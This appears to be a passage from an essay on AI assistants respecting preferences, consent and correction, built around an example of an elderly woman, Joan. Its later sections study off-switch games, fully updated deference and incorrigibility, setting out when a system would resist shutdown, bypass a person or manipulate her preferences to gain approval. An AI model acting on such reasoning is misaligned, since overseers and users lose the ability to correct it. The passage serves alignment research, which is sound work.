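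One limit is reflective endorsement. Let τ (tau) be the whole course of events, including how her preferences changed, and let θ (theta) be her preferences at the end. D(τ, θ) measures how dissatisfied she is with τ when she looks back on it from θ. It is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The system may follow a plan only if

D(τ, θ) < ε

where ε (epsilon) is the amount of regret that the designers are willing to tolerate. Kanwal and Tran note that the answer depends on when one stops the clock, and that a designer could instead average her regret over a period.

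This measure handles the cold walk well, since Joan was miserable for an hour and glad afterwards. Its weakness is that the system also affects θ. The system can make D small either by giving Joan a life that she would approve of anyway or by changing her until she approves of the life she has had.

For example, suppose D runs from 0 to 10 and the designers tolerate anything below 2. In one course of events, the assistant encourages Joan to see her card group. By spring she values company, and looking back she gives this course a 1 and the alternative, evenings of chat, a 7. In the other, the assistant fills her evenings with chat. By spring she has got used to it, and she gives the chat a 1 and the card group a 6. Both courses pass, but each would fail if the Joan from the other course judged it. The test therefore can't choose between them, for the same reason that Sunstein's criterion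 can't choose for Thomas. If one course is easier for the system to bring about, or scores better on its other goals, the system can take that course and still pass.

Because a system can win approval by changing what people want, Kanwal and Tran add a separate limit, which they call bounded influence. The difference between Joan's expected preferences under the system's plan and under a baseline must stay small, both at each step and in total. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, for a pupil, a human tutor. The evenings of chat would probably exceed this limit if the baseline were minimal intervention.

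But the limit compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the assistant were equally likely to make Joan much more sociable or much more solitary, her expected preferences might stay the same, even though the assistant would be certain to change her a great deal. A designer could fix this by comparing the full range of outcomes.

The framework sets three other limits. The system should not increase conflict between a person's passing wants and her deeper commitments, and it should not, on average, make her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what she wants. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran offer the framework as a sketch. They leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how much influence to allow, and they have not tested the framework on anyone. A later section covers the formal objectives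 that designers have built on these signals.

### Three ways of asking

Several research groups have tried to collect more considered judgements than a thumbs-up. They asked people before a system acts, while they are using it, or some time after it has acted.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model interview people about what they value. In their main study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched a simple simulation in which characters gather apples and rubbish from four small orchards, each with its own owner, and judged whether one character was behaving respectfully. Each person first commented on a few varied examples. The language model then guessed which features the person was going by and suggested others to consider. The person replied and could revise their earlier comments. Finally, the system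 asked about an example on which its judgement was especially uncertain. The record of the conversation then served as instructions for a second language model, which judged new examples on that person's behalf. Engineers call this second model a personal reward model, because its judgements could be used to train a system to behave as that person wants.

The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Afterwards each person labelled 50 examples, and the researchers checked how well the reward model predicted labels it had not been given. It scored 68% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. A version without the reflective conversation scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the scores were 65% with the conversation and 53% without it. Small neural networks trained on each person's own labels did worse than the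 conversations in the first study, at 59%, but better in the second, at 79%. The networks needed 30 labelled examples per person, whereas the conversations used four in the first study and six in the second.

People meant very different things by "respect". The researchers counted 12 features that participants used, and only two participants used the same set. A single reward model for everyone would have served many of them badly, and one trained on all the participants' labels did no better than chance.

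Several participants also said that the language model's suggestions during the interviews had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be one. But participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, so some of the improvement could have arisen because the language model suggested a criterion, the person adopted it, and the reward model then predicted that they would use it. To distinguish learning people's views from shaping them, the researchers would also have needed labels from before the conversation.

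Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had people rate a chatbot's answers twice, once straight away and again after they had had time to act on them. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. When they talked to a chatbot about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension prompted them to rate the answer. If an email on the same topic, such as a hotel booking, arrived later, the extension showed them the old conversation and prompted them to rate the answer again. The researchers collected 71 pairs of ratings, made 44 hours apart on average.

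Ratings mostly fell, and trust went down in 32 of the 40 pairs in which it changed. One participant, an estate agent, had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy before a colleague told her the policy was no longer in force. Of the five kinds of rating the researchers tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If nothing had really changed and the five tests were independent, at least one would still produce a p-value that low about one time in five. The evidence is therefore weak, particularly because there were eight participants and the conversations were mostly about homework.

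Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they can't tell whether a lower second rating reflects better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the event that one should have seen it coming. The repeated questions also affected one participant, who said they had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she became more critical. That may have been good for her, but it means the follow-up influenced her opinion as well as measuring it.

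In a third approach, people reflect while using the product. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos. YouTube chooses the videos partly from behaviour such as watching and liking, which shows what holds people's attention but not whether they are glad they watched. Users of the extension can write down what they want to see more of or avoid. As they scroll, it occasionally asks whether a video fits one of these preferences, or suggests a new one. For instance, if someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to filter out the rest. The extension also changes the feed by removing videos, inserting others, and imitating the user's clicks in the background to influence YouTube's choices.

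Eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to write or change their preferences. Each person could have up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. The Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average. The other group made one refinement in total, and one person in it forgot that the system existed. Videos that people had asked to see made up 49% of the Compass feeds and 20% of the others. The two groups found their systems about equally easy to use.

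The difference in refinements is large enough to take seriously even with 15 people, and it suggests that hardly anyone will reflect if they have to go somewhere else to do it. The difference in the feeds is less surprising, because Compass intervened in them much more often. Compass users also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but these differences were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that they were better off.

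Barua and colleagues found that people mostly named topics, such as guitar music or football. They rarely mentioned habits, such as watching compulsively, even though Compass also offered summaries of what they had been watching. The researchers suggest that prompts inside a feed draw people's attention to whatever is on the screen. A question about the current video is unlikely to make someone wonder whether to stop watching videos. Similarly, if the assistant only asks Joan about the conversation they have just had, she may never tell it that she would like fewer conversations.

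### Matching the signal to the decision

Joan can't spend a quarter of an hour reflecting on every small decision. For things that are minor and easy to undo, such as the volume of the radio, the assistant can go by how she feels at the moment. For anything that will shape her weeks, such as who she spends her evenings with, it should record what she wants before it starts, take her through a proper procedure for reflecting on it, and ask again after she has lived with the arrangement. If her answers disagree, it should show her both and let her decide, rather than pick the one that flatters it more. If the arrangement is likely to change Joan herself, the assistant also needs her consent.

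| Signal | What it captures | What it misses | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as what she watches or skips | What holds her attention | Whether she is glad that it does | No effort, but some loss of privacy |
| Feeling of the moment | Pain, boredom or pleasure while it lasts | Consequences, and her reasons for putting up with discomfort | Seconds each time, but frequent interruptions |
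| Prior preference | What she wanted before the system acted | Anything she has learned since; she may have had no settled preference | A question in advance |
| Later verdict | How things turned out, as she remembers them | How long the bad parts lasted, and whether the system changed her standards | A short question, which may come too late to prevent harm |
| Reflective endorsement | What she approves of after weighing facts and alternatives | Questions that nobody raised, and the influence of whoever asked | 16 to 18 minutes on average for one topic in the studies by Blair and colleagues, and longer for serious decisions |

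## Obtaining consent, including consent to being changed

Joan can approve of a plan after a week's thought without having told the assistant to go ahead with it. The assistant needs her permission before it does anything that matters. She hasn't really consented if she nods at a long explanation she hasn't followed, or agrees because she is afraid of losing her lifts to the card game.

Doctors have dealt with this problem the longest, though for much of history they didn't ask for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes ancient Greek advice to conceal most things from the patient. Informed consent replaced that attitude during the twentieth century. Now a doctor normally may not give a capable adult substantial treatment without her agreement, even if it would help her.

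### What makes a yes count

Valid consent has four conditions: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and capacity.

Courts have judged whether doctors disclosed enough by what doctors customarily mention, by what a reasonable patient would want to know, or by what this particular patient would want to know, given her own aims. A surgeon who has just met a patient may struggle to meet the last standard, but Joan's assistant knows that she plans her week around Thursday's cards, so it should tell her that a new tablet may make her drowsy on Thursday afternoons. It should also tell her the alternatives and whether the manufacturer gains if she agrees.

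Philosophers have asked whether consent still counts if a doctor tells the truth but begins and ends a bad prognosis with the hopeful news. A manufacturer with thousands of users could go much further by testing different wordings and keeping whichever gets the most agreement. Engineers may reasonably test how well people understand each wording, but they shouldn't choose one for how often people say yes.

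People can fail to understand what they are agreeing to even when disclosure is complete. A form that lists every serious risk may be too long to take in, and people who join medical trials tend to overestimate the benefits. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other party ought to disclose. That seems right when a doctor has explained things well and the patient wasn't listening. But a doctor who notices a misunderstanding about a serious risk should try again, and the assistant has more time to do this than any doctor. It can keep the explanation short, ask Joan to put it in her own words, and correct any mistakes.

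Coercion is the usual reason consent isn't voluntary, and it can involve an implicit threat. When a doctor asks her own patient to join her study, the patient may worry that refusing will affect his care. Bioethicists often treat his consent as invalid even if the doctor did nothing to cause the worry, because he depends on her. Joan depends on the assistant for her tablets, her calls and her lifts. Before she answers, the assistant should tell her that refusing will change nothing else, and its designers should make sure this is true. It also shouldn't keep asking until she gives in.

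Capacity is the ability to make the decision at hand. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes the test in the Mental Capacity Act for England and Wales. The law presumes that everyone over 16 has capacity. If someone challenges this, an assessor asks whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. To conclude that she lacks capacity, the assessor must also find that her inability comes from an impairment of the mind or brain. A person may have capacity for a simple decision but not for a complicated one, and helpers must take all practicable steps to help her decide. So if Joan is muddled in the evenings, the assistant should ask her in the morning. It shouldn't be the one to rule that she lacks capacity, because it would then be removing the person who is meant to judge it.

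These conditions apply to giving consent. A refusal of treatment often stands even when the patient is too ill-informed to give valid consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If Joan says no to a new arrangement because she has misunderstood it, the assistant can explain it again, but it has to leave things as they are in the meantime.

### Standing permission and the trouble with asking too often

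A patient consents to a routine blood test by holding out an arm when the nurse shows the needle, without signing a form. The need for a more demanding consent procedure grows with the risk, the effect on the person's life, how private the matter is, and how much it depends on disputed values. It also grows when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. Joan's assistant nearly always has both, because the manufacturer adjusts it according to how satisfied she is and no one sees most of what it does.

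For smaller matters, Joan can give standing permission, such as "move my walks to suit the weather". Philosophers are wary of authorizing an expert to do whatever the expert thinks best, but more relaxed about letting someone else decide until the person asks to take over again. People may be unable to give up some rights, such as the right to leave a medical trial. Joan's standing permissions should therefore cover a named kind of act, within limits she has set, and end as soon as she says so. The assistant needs fresh consent for anything outside those limits, anything hard to undo, any change to her medicine or relationships, and anything likely to alter what she wants.

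People may check requests less carefully when they are asked about everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of a programming tool approved 97% of its requests to run individual commands, but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that the users were careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

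Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the decline is steep, and it fits the common habit of clicking "accept" on everything. Asking less often wouldn't be enough, because five in six missed the danger even near the start. The assistant should ask Joan about whole plans, in words that make the choice plain, and its designers should block dangerous acts without relying on her to spot them.

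### Asking with the stimulator off

Consent is harder to obtain for a treatment that changes the person who has to judge it. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who was treated with deep brain stimulation, a current delivered through electrodes implanted in his brain three years earlier. The stimulation relieved his movement disorder but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but he could no longer leave his bed, and they found no setting that avoided both problems.

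The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, with a clear mind and a body that barely worked, or in a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors judged him competent when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed there, as he wished.

This procedure kept the treatment from influencing his decision about it. If the doctors had asked him while he was manic, the mania itself might have led him to choose to stay manic. The procedure also left him free to give up the clear-headed state for one in which he would no longer be able to decide, and he did.

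The procedure assumes that the man was a sound judge without stimulation, but he may not have been. According to *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*, almost a quarter of people with Parkinson's have mild cognitive impairment at diagnosis. *Access to device-aided therapies in advanced Parkinson's disease* cites a Dutch study that found no impairment of medical decision-making in patients without dementia, but most of those patients were at an early stage of the disease, and he wasn't. He was also bedridden when he answered, so he was experiencing one of the two bad states he had to choose between and only remembering the other.

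It also assumes that the unstimulated man speaks for the stimulated one. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more like himself when stimulated. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* objects that this is speculation, because it rests on her interpretation and he never said so.

Meier and D'Sa propose asking a patient with a brain stimulator to decide twice, once with the device on and once with it off. They imagine Ruth, whose stimulator eases her Parkinson's but lowers her mood. She has bowel cancer and must choose between a simple operation that would make her more comfortable and a harder one that might remove the tumour. With the device on, the harder operation seems unbearable to her. With it off, she feels she could manage it. She has capacity both times, so doctors can't use the capacity test to decide which answer to follow.

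Meier and D'Sa consider five ways of dealing with the conflict. Doctors could follow the answer Ruth gives in her usual state, her latest answer, or her earliest. They could show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again. Or they could revise the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice in both states. English law follows the latest decision made with capacity. Showing Ruth her earlier reasons is problematic because the stimulator is always either on or off, so she has no neutral state from which to compare the two sets of reasons. Meier and D'Sa don't choose among the five, because that would mean taking sides between rival philosophical accounts of what makes a preference authentic and what a self is. They also think doctors should warn patients before implanting a stimulator that it may affect their later decisions.

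Asking twice works with a stimulator because most of its effects fade within hours. Meier and D'Sa consider it impractical for treatments with longer-lasting effects. A habit of talking to the assistant every evening won't wear off in an afternoon, and nobody knows how long it would take. Conversation can also change a person. In *Ethical issues relating to deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) conclude that such stimulation raises the same ethical issues as psychotherapy or drugs. If so, a nonconscious system that sets out to change someone's feelings through conversation needs consent as much as a surgeon does, and has to rely more on what the person says beforehand.

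### Changes that a person can't assess in advance

The man with Parkinson's had at least lived in both conditions. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often have to choose without that advantage. Her best-known example is having a first child. You can't know what being a parent is like until you are one, so you can't estimate how good that future would be for you and compare it with the alternative. Becoming a parent may also change what you care about, so even a perfect description of that life would leave open whether to judge it by your present values or your later ones. Paul concludes that you can base such a choice only on whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you will become, not on how you imagine it will turn out.

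Other parents can tell you about the sleepless nights, but parenthood has changed them too. Their satisfaction has the same weakness as that of Thomas, who would have been content whichever way his doctor advised him.

If valid consent required full understanding, nobody could consent to an experience like this. Some philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey say it is enough to give the person a fair opportunity to decide, without fraud. Others say she can consent if she knows how little she understands, accepts that uncertainty, and still wants to go ahead. These replies show that she can give permission, but not that her consent is good evidence that the change will benefit her. A designer therefore shouldn't use a signed consent form as proof that a programme is good for people.

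### Instructions to a later self

A person who expects to change may try to settle in advance how others should treat her. In Homer, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks when others should honour such an instruction. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one, and who then pleads for blood in an emergency.

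Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him if he is in his right mind, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident has deranged him and he will recover his reason, they should follow the document. The predicted regret is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on whether he has the capacity to change his mind. It follows that Joan can't order her assistant to ignore her later self while that self is competent. That would be lock-in, which means holding someone to a judgement she would otherwise have revised.

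There is a long dispute about people who have permanently lost that capacity. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, retells the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order, and was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that before her illness she had signed an instruction to refuse life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. She now needs such treatment and is plainly enjoying her life.

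Dworkin would follow the instruction. He holds that we respect people's choices, even bad ones, so that they can shape a whole life by their own values. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, so her last competent decision stands. He also separates experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life good. A sailor's critical interest in preserving his boat can still matter after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo's earlier wish to avoid living with dementia is likewise still part of what is good for her.

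Rebecca Dresser disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, she argued in 1986 that a carer's decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so there is no use in serving interests the patient no longer has. She added that a drastic enough psychological change might leave a different person, whom the earlier one had no authority to bind. Dworkin accepts that many of his conclusions would fail if the person did change in this way, but he thinks that people remain the same person even through serious dementia. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that carers should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

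Agnieszka Jaworska disagrees with Dworkin's picture of dementia. She argues that a confused patient may still value her family or helping others, and need help only with how to act on those values. Carter goes further and would overrule Margo's instruction if the treatment were painless. She points out that people's values change for good reasons as their lives change. At eighteen she was certain that her life would be incomplete without a career in music, but she later realized that her band was bad. A defender of Dworkin can answer that dementia is less like these changes than like a powerful drug, and people don't want to be held to what they say under the influence of one.

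The argument for treating Margo seems stronger, because she enjoys her life and wrote the instruction without knowing what that life would be like. But Dresser's rule is less safe when the system applying it can also produce the contentment it relies on. An assistant could make a woman with dementia content to sit alone all day. If only her present contentment counted, nobody would have grounds to object. An earlier note saying that she always wanted company would at least give her daughter a reason to look into it.

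### Those who cannot consent

Carers have three ways of deciding with or for someone who can't give consent unaided. Supported decision-making comes first where possible. Pope (2023), in a lecture on advance directives, describes it as helping the patient to understand the choice while she stays in charge. Under substituted judgement, a proxy works out what the person would have chosen if she were able. Under best interests, the proxy chooses what would be good for her. The law generally prefers substituted judgement for people who used to have capacity, because their past decisions are evidence of what they would choose.

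An infant has no such past, so best interests is the only option, but that needn't mean treating everyone the same. A child or an adult with a cognitive impairment may be unable to compare two operations but still love dancing. A good proxy would ask which operation would let her dance. Animals can't say what they would have wanted, but they show what they like and what they try to escape. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that a person with dementia who can still exercise her will has a claim to have it respected. If she is right, it seems arbitrary to ignore a dog's resistance.

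A nonconscious proxy might do well at substituted judgement, which depends mainly on knowing the person. *Weighing Patient Preferences* cites a 2024 paper in which Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor" for this purpose. Such a system could also store far more of Joan's past remarks than her daughter remembers. Exhaustion or the hope of an inheritance wouldn't affect its judgement, although its manufacturer might have interests of its own.

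A system is less suited to judging best interests. Engineers can check a model of loneliness against what lonely people say, but infants and animals can't tell anyone how bad their pain is. A human proxy is guessing too, but she has been in pain, and her body is built much like the infant's. The system has no such experience or body to compare. It also couldn't care about the outcome the way a parent does. The President's Council on Bioethics wrote that no legal document can replace "wise and loving choices, made on the spot". Love doesn't make people accurate, but it gives them a reason to keep looking when the first answer is convenient. A system could reasonably give a human proxy records and predictions and leave the decision to her.

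### A programme for enjoying solitude

Suppose the assistant proposes six weeks of evening conversations meant to make Joan enjoy being alone. She has the capacity to consent, and she is lonely most evenings. The programme might help her, but it would also change the person whose satisfaction the manufacturer measures.

Joan's standing permission to chat doesn't cover changing what she enjoys, so the assistant has to ask. It should tell her plainly that this is the aim, and that she may come to want her card group less. It should add that she will probably be pleased with the result whether or not it was the best thing for her, and that the manufacturer will count her being pleased as a success. It should also offer to change her circumstances instead, with more lifts or a regular call from her daughter. She might reasonably ask why she should learn to like an empty house when there are people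 she would rather see.

The evening chats have already influenced her, so the assistant should suspend them for a few weeks before she decides. This is the nearest equivalent to switching off the stimulator, though a poor one, because her habit may outlast the break and she may be lonelier without the chats. Someone with no stake in her answer, perhaps her doctor, should ask whether she consents and have her explain the programme in her own words. If she refuses, the lifts and calls continue as before.

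Joan has lived alone for some time but has never liked it, so she can't know beforehand what liking it would feel like. She could agree to a fortnight as a trial, followed by another break and a fresh decision. Before starting, she could record what she values now and what would worry her, for instance, "If I stop going to cards, ask me why." The assistant would play the recording back to her at each decision. If she listens to it in the spring and still prefers her quiet evenings, her later decision overrides the recording. If she wants to stop after three days, she need only withdraw her consent.

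If Joan developed dementia halfway through the programme, the assistant should stop it, because she could no longer reconsider what it was doing to her. Her daughter could then use the recording to decide about the card game. If Joan now seems content at home but once said she never wanted to lose her friends, taking her to the game one Thursday would respect her earlier wish and take little effort. She can go again if she enjoys it, and her daughter can take her home if she is distressed.

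## Making sure the system accepts correction

Joan can end the solitude programme after three days only if the assistant stops when she tells it to. A nonconscious system may have a reason to prevent being switched off, even though it doesn't fear it, because it can't pursue its goal while it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An assistant whose goal is to get Joan out walking would be more successful if she couldn't cancel the walks.

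### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to give such a system a reason to leave the switch alone. The system should aim to do what is best for the person but be uncertain what that is. In the game the paper describes, the system moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the act and waiting while she either allows it or switches the system off.

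Let U be the act's value to the person, with zero meaning that nothing happens. The system doesn't know U and has only probabilities for its possible values. Acting yields the average of U, and switching off yields zero. If the system defers to her and she judges correctly, she allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring always yields the larger of U and zero. On average, deferring is therefore worth at least as much as acting or switching off, and it is worth more than either if the system gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad.

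The result depends on the person knowing something the system doesn't. If whether the power was cut depended on lightning, good acts would be stopped as often as bad ones, and the system could never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

Suppose the assistant is considering inviting Joan's former neighbour to lunch. The two women may have fallen out, so it estimates a probability of 0.6 that the lunch is worth +10 to Joan and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Inviting the neighbour without asking Joan has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If Joan is a perfect judge, asking her first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The extra 4 comes from Joan refusing the lunch when it would be bad for her.

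But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Suppose Joan errs with probability e, whether by refusing a lunch she would have enjoyed or by accepting one she will hate. Asking her then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring beats acting, which yields 2, only if e is below 0.4. If p is the system's confidence that the act is good, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e. The system therefore defers only if e is less than 1 − p, which means it considers Joan less likely than itself to be wrong.

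| Confidence that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defers only while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10e | 0.20 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

Deference that rests on evidence therefore weakens as the system grows confident. This can happen without a malfunction, simply because the system has lived with Joan for a few years and become good at predicting her.

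The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a bad lunch were worth −100 points instead of −10, a system with 95% confidence would defer until e reached about 0.34. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which the stakes lower the threshold. An assistant is 90% sure that a woman would like an expensive hotel. The booking is worth 45 to her on average if she would like it, and −5 if she wouldn't. The assistant does better by booking without asking once there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, for example because it mishears her or she is deceiving herself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the system's choice depends on only five statistics.

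Neth also points out that deferring differs from listening. A system that defers does what the person says, whereas one that only listens treats her answer as information and then decides for itself. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that an act is good for Joan, believes that she errs one time in ten, and hears her say "stop" halfway through. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls to

(0.95 × 0.1) ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

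So it has listened to her, and updated correctly, and it carries on.

### When obedience costs welfare

One argument for the assistant carrying on is that it still estimates the act is more likely than not to be good for her. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) defend a version of this view in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They think a driverless car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. They prove that if a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot that works out what she wants from her orders and acts on its best estimate will do better for her than one that always obeys. The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of her.

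In the simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. A more erratic person eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but the robot took longer to learn what she wanted.

They then gave the robot a faulty model. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. When the model left out things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose the assistant's model of a good week covers Joan's sleep, steps and mood but leaves out loyalty. When she insists on going out in the rain to sit with a card partner whose husband has died, the assistant can only count the order as a mistake.

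As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys all orders and checks whether its model can account for them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. This is sensible advice, although they don't say how anyone would know when to change it.

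### When the system's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers the harder case of a system with an error it can't detect. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe act, worth 1 to the person, and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One system in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus, so it assigns the bad outcome a value of +54 and takes the gamble whatever the person recommends. The bad outcome happens in 5% of games, which lowers the person's average score by 2.5 points per game. The person can't make up that loss, because nothing in the game is worth more than 2.

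Adding a stop instruction doesn't help. The faulty system would get zero for stopping and expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it carries on. The off-switch theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that the system's beliefs about the person are correct. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related objection that the theorem assumes the system is already trying to serve the person, which is itself hard to achieve.

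Carey next makes the system stop automatically whenever the person orders it to, even if it calculates that continuing is better. The person can now recommend the safe act and order a stop if the system gambles. She gets 1 from a sound system and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can gamble in a way that the order can't stop, it does so, and the losses return.

Rewarding the system for letting itself be stopped doesn't solve this either. If the reward is large, even a system that is working well shuts itself down to collect it. If the reward exactly matches what the system would have gained by carrying on, the system is nearly indifferent, and a trivial gain from avoiding being stopped can lead it to do so.

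The trial period that Milli and colleagues suggest would catch only some faulty models. Carey imagines a system that can't tell two of a person's actions apart. Because it counts both as one action, it predicts her orders perfectly but always performs the worse of the two. If the better one is shutting down, the system passes the trial but never shuts down.

He concludes that the stop function should be a small, simple module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system should have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage or avoid it. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't show how to build it.

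### When the system has nothing left to learn

Researchers call another objection the problem of fully updated deference. A system that is unsure what Joan wants can do better by watching her until it has learned all it can from her behaviour, and then acting on what it has learned, than by deferring to her forever. After that, it learns nothing new when she says "stop", so it no longer has its reason to obey her.

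Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute over this between Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to consult people, but only about the colour.

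Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that if a system really has learned what Joan wants, it does her no harm when it stops deferring to her. On this view, the objection applies only to systems that began with the wrong assumptions, and the remedy is to begin with better ones. This is a fair reply, but it gives up much of the off-switch game's appeal. As Neth points out, the uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and now they have to correctly specify the system's starting beliefs about those preferences.

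A better reply is that Joan keeps changing, so the assistant never finishes learning about her. In the models used by Milli and colleagues and by Carey, what the person wants is fixed, and an assistant built on them would assume the same. After a few years, it might know in great detail what Joan wanted when it arrived, but not what she wants now. An assistant that allowed for change would stay uncertain and so have reason to keep asking. But it might also predict how she will change, or bring the change about, which the next section discusses.

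### When the system knows something the person doesn't

In all these cases, a system stops deferring because it doubts the person's judgement or gives her answer too little weight. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can have reason to bypass a person even when she never errs and it shares her goals exactly.

In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of these systems, and it can see which one but she can't. The four combinations of system and code are equally likely. Code for the old system is worth +3 there and −1 on the new system, where it simply fails. Code for the new system is worth +5 there and −5 on the old system, which it crashes.

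If the assistant always asks, the woman has to decide without knowing which code it has. On the old system, running the code averages −1, so she refuses. On the new system it averages +2, so she agrees. Always asking therefore averages 1. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code. She knows this policy, so when it asks, she can infer that the code is new. The outcomes are then +3, −1, 0 and +5, for an average of 7/4.

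If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would allow the two good combinations and refuse the others, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. But they also construct cases in which giving the person some more information, or adding one message to those the system can send, makes the best policy defer less.

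So before asking Joan to decide, the assistant should tell her everything it knows that bears on the decision. It can do that when the decision is about lunch with a neighbour. It would be harder if its reasons came from patterns across thousands of other users that nobody could put into words, and more of a system's knowledge may well take that form as the system improves.

### Correction as a right

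In the off-switch game, the system obeys because the person's answer is good evidence of what would benefit her. Designers can also build a system that obeys because she is entitled to stop it, however confident it is that continuing would benefit her. An earlier section gave the philosophical grounds for this right. The engineering question is how to build the right into the system's objective.

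Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk and dropping it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once told to drop it, he would rather drop it. A system could have similar conditional preferences. A request to stop would also be evidence that something is wrong, especially if the person is emphatic. Thorstad doubts that existing arguments or tests show that systems would resist such requests when catastrophe is at stake.

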